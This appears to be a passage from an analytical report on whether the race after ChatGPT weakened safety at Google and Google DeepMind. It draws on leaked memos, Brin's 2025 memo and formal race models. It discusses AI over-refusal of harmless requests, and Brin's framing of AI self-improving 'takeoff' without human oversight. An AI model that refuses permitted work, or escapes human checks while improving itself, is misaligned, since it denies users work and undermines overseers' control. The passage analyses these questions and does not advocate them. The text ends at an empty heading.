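# How competition after ChatGPT affected safety priorities at Google DeepMind

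## Google's position before and after ChatGPT

Google DeepMind (GDM) is the artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It builds Gemini, a family of AI models that runs the Gemini chatbot and many features of Google Search. Alphabet formed the laboratory in April 2023 by merging DeepMind and Google Brain. Five months earlier, OpenAI, a far smaller company, had released the chatbot ChatGPT, and Google had been trying to catch up since then. Critics inside and outside Google say this competition made the company less cautious. Whether they are right depends partly on how cautious Google was before ChatGPT, and why.

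### Why Google kept its chatbots back

Much of the research behind ChatGPT came from Google, whose researchers invented the transformer, the network design used in modern large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce language). Google also had a chatbot, LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). LaMDA became famous in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient. It was not, and Google fired him after he posted a conversation with it (Fortune, 2023). TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* rated LaMDA as more capable than ChatGPT.

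Gaurav Nemade, the first product manager to run LaMDA, told TheWrap that Google thought hard about anything that could damage its reputation and tended to be conservative. Chatbots of that generation mixed fiction with fact and could produce hate speech or answers biased against women and people of colour. A start-up could tolerate complaints about this, but Google had spent decades building a brand that people trusted for answers. It also employed people to check that new technology was fair and ethical before it was released.

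Chatbots also posed a risk to Google's advertising business. Grant and Metz, whose New York Times report of 21 December 2022 is the main source for this period, noted that advertising brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue in 2021. People click on ads while they look through a page of links, and a chatbot that answers in two sentences gives them little reason to do so. Search Engine Land, summarising a Wall Street Journal account, raised the concern that publishers would lose visitors if a bot condensed millions of websites into a paragraph without naming its sources.

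Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, has emphasized quality concerns. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), he said that Google would probably have launched its chatbot "a few months down the line" and that it "still had a lot of issues at that time". He was explaining, years later, why a rival had beaten Google, and he did not say which date he was counting from, so we can't tell from the remark how many months of testing Google gave up, if any.

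Before November 2022, all these motives favored delay, so it is hard to tell how much weight Google gave to safety. A company that delays a product to protect its ad revenue looks the same from outside as one that delays it to protect users. Once a rival's chatbot was drawing people away from Search, the commercial reason to wait became a reason to hurry, which put at risk whatever protection the delay had given users. Fortune noted in the same 2023 article that, before ChatGPT, Google had already ousted prominent researchers who were examining the risks of language models, so a dispute between Google and its safety-minded staff is not by itself evidence that the race with OpenAI caused it.

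### The code red and the merger

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, Google's management had declared a "code red", an internal alarm that puts one problem ahead of other work. ChatGPT threatened Search, the subject of Fortune's *Inside Google’s scramble to reinvent its $160 billion search business*. One executive told Grant and Metz that the response was make or break for Google's future.

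The two reporters found from a memo and an audio recording that Pichai had upended the work of numerous groups. Google reassigned teams from its research division, Trust and Safety (which handles harmful content and abuse in Google's products) and other departments to help develop and release AI prototypes and products. The reassignment was to last until a company conference in May 2023.

The assignment of Google's Trust and Safety staff to a new chatbot, reported by Grant and Metz, is the earliest concrete fact in the case. It is often read as Google taking these staff off safety work. That may be right, but they may also have been looking for ways the chatbot could go wrong, as a safety team should. Grant and Metz did not say how many people were reassigned or describe their new duties.

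Li's *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT* highlighted a passage in the same report about a company memo, which described a struggle to deploy advanced AI without harming users or society, and a possible cap of 500,000 users on prototypes. SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022) relayed that Google might release some early prototypes under lower trust and safety standards, with a warning that they could produce false or offensive statements. A small release with a warning is a normal way to test software, but the standard was lower than the one Google had applied to LaMDA a few months before, and the memo tied the change to ChatGPT.

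The orders became more specific in 2023. In January, CNBC reported from internal documents that Google's cloud unit was running a code red project called Atlas and that the company was asking more employees to test LaMDA-based chat products. Bloomberg's sources, as relayed by The Decoder, said the code red required Google to add generative AI within months to every major service with more than a billion users. The first public result was Bard, Google's chatbot, later renamed Gemini.

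In April 2023 Pichai merged Google Brain and DeepMind. Google Brain had developed inside Google, close to its products. DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis had co-founded in London in 2010 and Google had bought in 2014, was famous for AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, and for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory, which put him in charge of Google's main models. He had spent his career working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which GDM uses to mean a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, and he now also had to compete with rivals on products.

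The code red took place at Google in December 2022, before GDM existed, and the departments that Grant and Metz named were Google's. The code red therefore does not by itself prove what happened to safety work at DeepMind.

### Google's place in the race since 2023

Google trailed OpenAI in 2023. Quartz, drawing on a WIRED investigation, reported that the company gave a team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT. Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge, recalled the instruction as "quality over speed, but fast". Google released the first Gemini model in December 2023, and a series of embarrassments followed. But by March 2025, Gemini models were among the top-ranked on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between competing answers.

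Google took the lead in November 2025 with Gemini 3, which it released across its products on the first day and, by its own account, brought into Search faster than any earlier model. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm that soon afterwards criticized Gemini harshly, called Gemini 3 Pro arguably the best model in the world at the time. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own code red, moved resources to ChatGPT and delayed other plans, including advertising. OpenAI still had the larger audience, with Goldman reporting 800 million weekly users for OpenAI and 650 million monthly users for Gemini.

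Google's fastest deployment into Search came with the model that put it ahead of its competitors, which suggests that being behind was not its only reason to hurry. The lead was also small and brief. Cai (2026) wrote in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* that Gemini only "briefly overtook" its competitors, and by April 2026 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was urging hundreds of GDM employees to move faster as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, pulled ahead.

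By the summer Google was plainly behind again. It had announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May and promised to ship it in June, but it missed that date and a second one in mid-July, according to Fortune (2026) in August. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the model was late because internal tests showed it lagging behind rivals in areas such as coding. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, published in the month when Hassabis gave up the daily running of the laboratory, reported that some company sources partly blamed low morale. Google kept releasing smaller models, and in early September Fortune (2026) counted four of the cheaper Flash models in 106 days but no flagship. By then SemiAnalysis had put Google's chance of returning to the frontier at zero.

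That forecast lasted about two months. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one Intelligence Index, and its articles trace the recovery:

| Date (2026) | Model | Index score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 (new version of the index) | first |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | 61 (new version) | third |

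Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a score of 30 for Google's previous model above the Flash class. Artificial Analysis changed the index in late October, so the scores of 53 and 59 are not comparable. On the new version, Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Carbon lost first place within three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Neon behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, Google claimed third place overall and first place among coding agents, the field where it had been weakest in August.

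At the end of November 2026, Google is back among the top three laboratories, but its leaders are no calmer. Business Standard's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* reported on 30 November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of GDM, had told the Financial Times that "being at the frontier is priority zero".

### Product safety and frontier safety

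"Safety" at Google refers to two kinds of work. Product safety means preventing harmful, false or offensive output in products that people use now, through filters, refusals and review. It failed when AI Overviews, the Gemini-written summaries at the top of Google Search, included advice to eat glue and rocks. Frontier safety means preventing severe harm from highly capable models, such as help with building weapons, cyberattacks, or a loss of human control. It includes a commitment Kavukcuoglu described to the Financial Times. He said that Gemini models increasingly help to develop their successors, and that Google would keep humans overseeing the process for fear of losing control as the systems grow more capable.

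People often present evidence about product safety as evidence about work on catastrophic risk, and vice versa. Google's concerns about LaMDA were all about product safety, which was also the Trust and Safety department's job. The code red is therefore not evidence that researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities lost anything. Likewise, a long policy on catastrophic risk does not make a chatbot's medical advice better.

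Competition may also affect factual accuracy and frontier safety differently. Customers notice false answers and can switch to a competitor, so a company in a race has some reason to reduce them. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis, Carbon had a hallucination rate (roughly, how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know) of 11%, against 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That was up from 4% for Argon a month earlier, but still the second lowest of any model. Customers can't as easily tell whether Google spent long enough checking a model for weapons uplift. If the race does damage at Google, I expect outsiders to notice it last in frontier safety.

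### What would count as evidence

Companies seldom announce that they have made safety a lower priority, so outsiders usually have to infer such a change from the things it would affect.

- Time for testing: how long evaluators have a finished model before its release. The pace of releases is a poor substitute. GDM shipped four models in seven weeks this autumn, but Kavukcuoglu says that each generation has at least a year of research behind it and that several teams work in parallel, as DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reported.
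- Disclosure: whether Google publishes safety results, and when. In spring 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer sets out a model's tests, limits and safety results. A spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April, and a week later Fortune (2025) found that it had still not appeared.
- Staff and computing power: who works on safety, and how much hardware they get. Hardware is scarce even for the favoured teams; SemiAnalysis described Gemini and Google's cloud business as fighting desperately over it.
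- Written rules: what Google promises, and which promises it rewrites or drops.
- Who can stop a launch. After ChatGPT, Google set up a fast track called the "Green Lane" to get AI products past its fairness and ethics reviewers sooner. A reviewer who has to answer quickly may still have a veto, or may have kept only the title.

The last of these probably matters most and is the hardest to observe, since a veto that nobody uses leaves no trace.

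If one of these signs moves in the wrong direction, competition is only one of at least four possible causes.

Fortune's *Google AI* page lists an Agence France-Presse report of 5 February 2025 that Google had given up its pledge to keep AI out of weapons and surveillance. The decision came a few weeks after Donald Trump returned to office and more than two years after ChatGPT's release. This timing suggests the new government was a more likely cause than ChatGPT, though it doesn't rule out that Google wanted defence contracts because its rivals were getting them.

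Some safeguards worked badly. In early 2024, Gemini's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, and Google admitted that it had "missed the mark". Users also complained about over-refusal, where the chatbot turned down harmless requests because its safeguards were too broad. Loosening such a filter fixes a fault in the product and may not make it less safe. To count the change against Google, we would need to know which requests the model now accepts that it should still refuse.

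Google has also grown. Alphabet expects to spend around $205 billion this year, mostly on AI infrastructure, and Google releases far more models than it did in 2023. If a laboratory publishes one of three reports late, and later three of twelve, the number of late reports has tripled but the share has fallen from a third to a quarter. Similarly, the number of safety staff can rise while their share of the laboratory falls. Counts of late reports or safety researchers therefore mean little without the number of releases and the size of the whole staff.

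## What models of technology races predict

The claim that competition weakens safety predates ChatGPT. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) expressed it as a short mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice*, written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and the winner's precautions determine the chance of disaster. The model omits nearly everything about real companies, but its formula relates a leader's caution to the size of its lead, so we can use it to predict when a firm like Google should be most tempted to cut corners.

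### The model

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. With a high µ, skill mostly decides the race. With a low µ, a team gains more by taking risks.
- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *c − s* is the team's score, and the highest score wins.
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing to another. It runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

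The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. Capability and safety are measured on the same scale, so giving up 0.3 of safety helps a team as much as being 0.3 more capable.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the number that matters is the lead of the best team over the second best, written ∆. The paper gives the result in a few lines. The algebra behind it runs as follows:

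1. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower starts ∆ behind, so it can win only with a safety level below s − ∆.
2. If the follower wins that way, its expected payoff is its own safety level, just under s − ∆.
3. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s.
4. Overtaking therefore pays when s − ∆ is greater than (1 − e) × s, which is the same as s being greater than ∆/e.

The leader chooses as much safety as it can have without losing, which is s = ∆/e. If its lead, ∆, is at least as large as e, it can choose total safety.

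If enmity is 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety level below 0.4, which would make its expected payoff less than 0.4. It has no reason to try, because letting the leader win gives it an expected payoff of 0.4 (half of 0.8).

If the lead were only 0.1 and the leader still chose a safety level of 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.7, which would give it a better payoff than the 0.4 it would get from losing. The leader would have to lower its own safety level in response, and the follower could undercut it again, until the leader's level fell to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The leader is as capable as before and wins in both cases, but the smaller lead raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 80%.

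The leader's safety level at other values of enmity is:

| Enmity | Lead of 0.4 | Lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |

Nobody gains from the close race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model for firms and gives a formula for each firm's expected payoff before it knows its rank. With two firms and an enmity of 0.5, that payoff is three quarters of the expected safety level, so both firms would be better off if both were careful. But a firm that is careful alone may lose the race.

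### Teams, hostility and information

More teams make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it. Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

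The paper's surprising result is that more information can increase the risk of disaster, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, the paper's formulas put the chance of disaster at zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if every team knows them all. With five teams, the three figures are 60%, 67% and 67%.

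There are exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. When teams know only their own capabilities and µ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take chances and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

### Adding luck to the race

In Armstrong's model, the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of that model but adds luck, and applies it to two states racing for a military technology. Each state's chance of winning rises smoothly with its score, and a parameter called decisiveness, *m*, sets how steeply. Under the paper's formula, a score 0.1 above the rival's gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 65% when it is 6 and over 99% when it is 50.

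Low decisiveness makes the race safer, since cutting safety only slightly improves a team's odds of winning. The effect of public knowledge of capabilities also depends on decisiveness. Such knowledge can reveal a wide gap, which eases competition, or a narrow one, which intensifies it. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the easing effect is larger unless decisiveness (m) is high; in the case they plot, the switch comes at an m of 6. As m grows without limit, their model reproduces Armstrong's formula for the leader and adds one for the follower, whose safety level is 1 − e times the leader's.

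It is hard to estimate m for Google. OpenAI kept its larger audience after Gemini 3 overtook its models, so a small advantage in quality doesn't seem to win the chatbot market outright. That suggests low decisiveness and a weaker incentive than Armstrong's formula implies. But if executives believe that the first company to reach AGI takes everything, they will behave as if m were high, whatever its true value.

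*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), reaches a different conclusion from Armstrong's model about close races. In each period, its two competitors choose whether to deploy a technology or wait until they understand it better. A follower that is hostile enough, and capable enough to have some chance, gambles on a risky version while it is behind, and the danger falls if it catches up. A follower with no chance gives up, so the danger is greatest when a strong competitor is some distance behind.

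### Predictions for Google

Before ChatGPT, Google had reason to think it was well ahead in chatbots. The models predict that a firm with a large lead will be almost as safe as possible, and Google did hold LaMDA back. ChatGPT's release showed that the lead was much smaller than Google had thought, or gone, so the models predict that Google would suddenly loosen its safety standards at the end of 2022. The timing of Google's code red fits this prediction, but commercial panic alone would explain the timing equally well.

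The predictions differ for the years after that. Under Armstrong's formula, safety should be lowest when the top firms are nearly level, whichever one leads. That would make 2023, when Google was well behind, less dangerous than the period since spring 2025. In the draft by Stafford and colleagues, the main danger is a rich and capable firm that has fallen behind, as Google had in 2023 and again in the summer of 2026.

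In Armstrong's model, a firm with a comfortable lead should take more precautions, up to the point where the follower would be tempted to overtake. A firm with a narrow lead has almost no room to do so. Google's leads with Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 Carbon were brief, so the model gives little reason to expect longer testing for either release. If their safety reports turned out as thin as the ones Google published while it trailed, that would fit Armstrong's model and count against the simpler explanation that Google reduces precautions only to catch up.

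### Where Google doesn't fit

The teams in the model start with nothing to lose, but Google has a trusted brand, and a failure of its own product hurts it more than a failure of someone else's. In the worked example, where the lead is 0.1 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader can hold its safety level at only 0.2. If the follower lost an extra 0.5 for causing the disaster itself, the leader could hold its safety level at 0.65, because the follower would no longer gain by overtaking. This helps only while the firm with the reputation is behind. If Google has a narrow lead over a start-up with little to lose, it must still cut safety or let the start-up overtake it. The second is roughly what happened with LaMDA and ChatGPT.

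Google's search business, by contrast, implies higher enmity in the model, because a rival's success could take away income Google already has as well as deny it the prize. The follower's enmity matters most, because its temptation to overtake limits how safe the leader can be. If the follower's enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, a leader that is 0.4 ahead has to lower its safety level from 0.8 to 0.4. ChatGPT probably raised Google's enmity as well as shrinking its lead.

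The model also assumes that a disaster would ruin everyone equally. This assumption fits frontier safety better than the product safety concerns Google had in 2022, because product failures mainly harm users and the company itself.

Google's race has no finish line, as it releases a model, loses first place and releases another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race of this kind between two profit-seeking firms. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from pausing to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, *g*. When the more advanced firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at rate *β*.

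The outcome depends on how the shared risk compares with two cutoffs. The firms race if the risk is below (1 − g) × (α − β). If it is above (1 − g) × α, racing at every stage is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing is. Under pacing, the leader may stop and wait, and firms that are level and not too far above the safety threshold hold back together. Between the cutoffs, either racing or pacing can sustain itself. If α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a risk of 0.9, both firms would prefer pacing, but a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once, and that small difference is enough to keep the race going.

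If Google leads, caution could therefore be rational or pointless, depending on how it expects OpenAI and Anthropic to respond. Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong about information. If firms can hide a capable internal model until they deploy it, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone notices. Secrecy may make a single race less intense, but firms that compete repeatedly need to be able to monitor each other.

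Alphabet owns a large stake in Anthropic, one of its main rivals. In April 2026 it committed $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, with $30 billion more to follow if Anthropic meets performance targets, according to Business Standard's *Google strengthens AI push with $40 billion investment in Anthropic*. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini & Claude* (2026) put the existing stake at 14.5%, without naming a source. Alphabet's holdings in private companies were worth $124.3 billion on 30 June. Arab48's *حصة "ألفابت" في "أنثروبيك" ترتفع إلى 124 مليار دولار* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported that most of this was a single investment, which a source identified as Anthropic.

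In the model, a share in a rival's success lowers enmity. Suppose Google's enmity towards Anthropic would otherwise be 0.5, and Google receives 14.5% of the prize if Anthropic wins. Its enmity falls to 0.355, and an Anthropic that is 0.1 ahead can choose a safety level of 0.28 instead of 0.2, which is a modest gain. If Google is ahead, Anthropic's enmity limits the safety level Google can choose, and Alphabet's shares in Anthropic don't reduce that enmity. The shares also don't reduce enmity between Google and OpenAI.

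Also, Alphabet owns the stake in Anthropic, while GDM's leaders are responsible for Gemini. Brin was urging GDM staff to catch up with Anthropic in the same month that Alphabet agreed to invest up to $40 billion in the company. The investment doesn't seem to have made people at GDM more relaxed about losing.

### From incentive to behaviour

These models can show that, under stated assumptions, a firm has an incentive to cut safety even if it isn't reckless or ill-intentioned, but they can't show that Google acted on that incentive. Nobody has measured Google's enmity or its lead in the units the formula uses, and if both numbers can be chosen freely, the model can fit almost any safety record.

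A more elaborately calibrated model still doesn't show that any laboratory is racing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumed that three racing laboratories would pass through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, and calculated that a common rule maximising their joint payoff would stretch it to 69 months. The 18 months and the accompanying 75% chance of catastrophe came from a published scenario, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would choose the assumed speed. The comparison is still useful for thinking about policy. It supports the point that one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule for all, since rivals slow down only part of the way.

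There is a little evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback, up to 10%, 60% or 90%. The results didn't support the preregistered hypotheses. Unsafe choices were about equally common when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, and participants' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

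In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most robust finding was that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. Being ahead made unsafe play less likely when both players had just played safe. But that effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), so the evidence for the "falling behind" in the title is rather thin. Unsafe play also put only the player at risk, whereas a catastrophe from a frontier model would affect everyone.

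If the stronger result also holds for companies, Google's choices should depend more on what OpenAI and Anthropic have just done than on Google's own rank in the race. Checking this would require dated records of the decisions, including who argued for a shorter test and which rival they mentioned.

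## What Google's leaders told staff

Google does not publish the arguments behind its launch decisions. Outsiders have to rely on a handful of documents, most of them leaked, in which its leaders told staff what to prioritize. The documents clearly show that the leaders wanted speed. What they wanted done about safety is harder to tell, because they seldom mentioned it.

### The Green Lane

A slide presentation from the weeks after the code red is the document that comes closest to showing a change in safety procedure. *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* (Grant, 2023) reported that Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products that year and demonstrate a version of Search with chatbot features. It cited the slides, which the New York Times had reviewed, and two people who knew the plans.

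According to the slides, Pichai had tried to speed up product approvals, and Google was changing its reviews in three ways:

- It was using its fast track, the Green Lane, to get quicker approvals from its fairness and ethics reviewers.
- It would find ways for the teams that develop AI to carry out their own reviews.
- It would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take when releasing the technology.

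A review can be faster without being worse. If a product waits three weeks in a queue and then spends two days with a reviewer, a fast track can shorten the wait and still give the reviewer two days. Letting a team review its own product is riskier. Engineers know their system better than an outside reviewer does, but they have a launch date to meet, and launch dates were the reason for the change.

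Changing the acceptable level of risk is a more fundamental change than reducing reviewers' time or independence. Suppose that reviewers used to block a chatbot that gave an offensive answer once in 1,000 conversations, and that Google now accepts one in 100. The same reviewers would approve a worse product, even with as much time and independence as before.

Google's word "recalibrate" could mean accepting more risk or less. Sam Altman tweeted that it "means 'increase' obviously", and promised that OpenAI would accept less and less risk as its models became more powerful. He ran the company Google was chasing and had reason to embarrass Google, but his reading is the natural one, because a plan to take less risk would be out of place in a presentation about rushing to launch 20 products.

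This document links competition to a safety process more directly than any of the others. Within two months of ChatGPT's release, Google had responded in part by changing how it reviewed products. But the change concerned product safety at Google before Google DeepMind existed, and the slides described a plan. We can't say how much Google's acceptable level of risk changed without knowing the old and new levels, and it is unclear whether the Green Lane ever applied to Gemini.

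Grant also described the return of Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time at the company since giving up their daily roles in 2019. In December 2022, at Pichai's invitation, they held several meetings with executives, reviewed the AI product strategy, approved plans and suggested ways to put more chatbot features into Search. Tabahriti pointed out in *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback* that both men were still on Alphabet's board. Brin remained involved after these meetings, while Page has little further part in this account.

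### Brin's memo of February 2025

Late in 2024, Pichai told Google employees that 2025 would be critical, that the stakes were high and that the company had to move faster. CNBC obtained the audio, and PYMNTS's *Google Co-Founder Pushes AI Team to Work 60-Hour Weeks* quoted his remarks alongside the memo Brin sent a couple of months later.

Brin's memo went to hundreds of GDM employees who worked on Gemini. The New York Times reported it first, and a day later The Verge's *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’* printed the full text. Brin opened by congratulating staff on two years of work. He then wrote that competition had "accelerated immensely and the final race to AGI is afoot", and that Google could win it but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He went on to make nine points:

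| Brin's heading | What he asked for |
|---|---|
| Code | The most efficient coders and AI scientists in the world, working with Google's own AI |
| Productivity | About 60 hours of work a week |
| Location | Office attendance at least every weekday, beside people working on the same thing |
| Organization | Clear responsibility, with shared management and technical leadership |
| Simplicity | Simple solutions, and ideally one model for many uses |
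| Excellence | Tests, data sources and dashboards that all work |
| Speed | Fast products, models and internal tools |
| Iterate at small scale | Many quick, small experiments before large ones |
| No punting | Capable products that trust their users |

Brin's point about code matters most for frontier safety. He wrote that AGI will come with "takeoff", when AI improves itself, so how well Google's models could code mattered more than anything else. Safety researchers worry that if AI systems speed up their own development, people could lose the ability to check or correct what the systems do. Brin presented takeoff as the way to win. He expected early systems to need "a lot of human help", but he didn't ask for human oversight once they could do without that help.

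Brin recommended a 60-hour week, which he called "the sweet spot of productivity", and warned that people who work much longer can burn out. He criticized the small number who do the bare minimum as unproductive and demoralizing to everyone else. Longer hours could let testers run more safety tests before a launch, or they could bring the launch forward. Brin didn't say which he had in mind, but his memo was about a race, which suggests he meant earlier launches.

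To keep things simple, he wrote, staff should not post-train a separate model (train it further for a particular use) if a prompt (a written instruction to the model) does the job. He wanted one recipe and one model that staff could prompt for different uses. This could help safety by leaving fewer versions to test, but it could also hurt safety because a dangerous fault in the model would affect every product built on it.

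Two of Brin's points would help safety testers if staff took them seriously. He listed evals, the tests that developers run on models, first among the things that must work properly. He also warned against "overfitting to evals", which means tuning a model to score well on a test without getting better at what the test is meant to measure. He was thinking of capability, but overfitting would make safety tests worthless too.

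The words "safety", "risk" and "harm" don't appear in Brin's memo. "Responsibility" appears once, in the point about who manages what. Brin also didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework, which GDM had published nine months earlier. The framework sets out the dangerous capabilities GDM tests for and what it does when a model reaches them.

This omission alone proves little, since Brin also left out revenue and nobody concludes that Google had stopped caring about it. But he did mention safeguards in his last point, and only to complain about them.

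### Too many refusals, or too much caution?

"We can't keep building nanny products," Brin wrote. He said Google's products were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds", and that the company should build capable products and trust its users. A punt is presumably a reply in which the chatbot drops the question or sends the user somewhere else.

Read charitably, Brin was attacking over-refusal. He wrote about products and users, and "nanny" is a word for fussing over adults who can look after themselves. A year earlier, clumsy safeguards in Google's image generator had embarrassed the company as badly as missing safeguards can. Refusing to discuss poisons with a crime novelist protects nobody and sends the novelist to a competitor. If this was all Brin meant, the researchers who test whether Gemini could help people develop weapons had no reason to worry, since they don't write the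 filters that cause such refusals.

But over-refusal and frontier safety overlap more than this reading implies. When tests show that a model could help someone make a weapon, one of the developer's main defences is to make the product refuse such requests, and that refusal is also a filter. Brin complained about filters "of various kinds" and made no exception for those that guard against catastrophe. His complaint doesn't cover the tests, but it may cover the safeguards that depend on them.

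The Verge took a darker view, writing that Brin was using his power "to seemingly push for removing Gemini's guardrails". Whatever the details of his complaint, his message could arguably discourage safety checks. A founder had told staff that they were in the final race, that some colleagues were dragging everyone down and that the products were too careful. An engineer who wanted two more weeks to check a model might not ask for them because of how the request would look, even if Brin never forbade it.

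This is plausible, but it is a guess about how hundreds of people felt about an email. GDM's safety researchers had their own managers and a published policy they could cite. Some may have been unconcerned, or agreed with Brin that Gemini refused too much.

If the memo led Google only to correct over-refusal, Gemini should have answered more harmless questions afterwards while refusing dangerous ones as often as before. If it made Google less cautious in general, requests to delay a launch for safety reasons should have become rarer, and testers should have had less time. The public can roughly check the prediction about refusals by putting the same questions to old and new models, but only Google can check the one about delays.

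Competition may not fully explain Brin's complaint about "nanny products". The Verge pointed out that he and Pichai had attended Donald Trump's inauguration the month before. Attacking such products would have suited the new administration as well as a company facing competition. Brin named competition as his reason for urgency, but the only reason he gave for disliking the filters was that he wanted capable products.

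### What Brin can order and what he can only urge

Brin had no formal authority over the staff he was writing to. He had stepped down as president in 2019 and kept only his board seat. Hassabis, who ran GDM, did not send the memo.

Brin has more power than his board seat alone gives him, though. According to Penchan, a blog about AI companies, Alphabet's outside shareholders cannot overrule him and Page when the two agree. So although Brin doesn't manage the people who maintain Gemini's filters, he and Page can together make the final decisions at the company that employs those people and Pichai.

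Brin also has influence because he is actively involved. In *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*, Love, Ghaffary and colleagues quoted him describing his role at an event in June 2026. "I poke and prod him and the team," he said of Kavukcuoglu, admitting that he was a little disruptive at times. He said Kavukcuoglu organised the groups and got them to deliver. One of Cai's sources told Reuters that Brin used the implicit power of a co-founder to steer resources towards the areas he favoured. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his involvement.

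So in practice, staff have good reason to treat Brin's suggestions as more than suggestions. The 2025 memo provides two tests of whether they did.

Office attendance was one of Sergey Brin's most concrete requests. His memo did not change Google's official policy of at least three days a week in the office, according to the Times' reporting, which Ma (2025) relayed in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week*.

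A year and a half later, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a GDM engineer who reported working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". The engineer blamed the amount of work and the feeling of having to catch up, but also said that telling people to work 60 hours constantly doesn't usually go well. This is one person's account, and the race alone might have produced the same hours. Still, it shows how a laboratory's habits can match a leader's wishes without a formal rule change.

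Nobody has publicly tied Brin's memo to a filter that Google removed, a test it shortened or a launch rule it changed. Google did release Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card that spring, but Brin had written nothing about publishing safety results, and the order of the two events doesn't show that one caused the other. Given what happened with working hours, the memo could have had an effect even if no rule changed, but so far there is no evidence that it affected safety.

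### The coding gap with Claude

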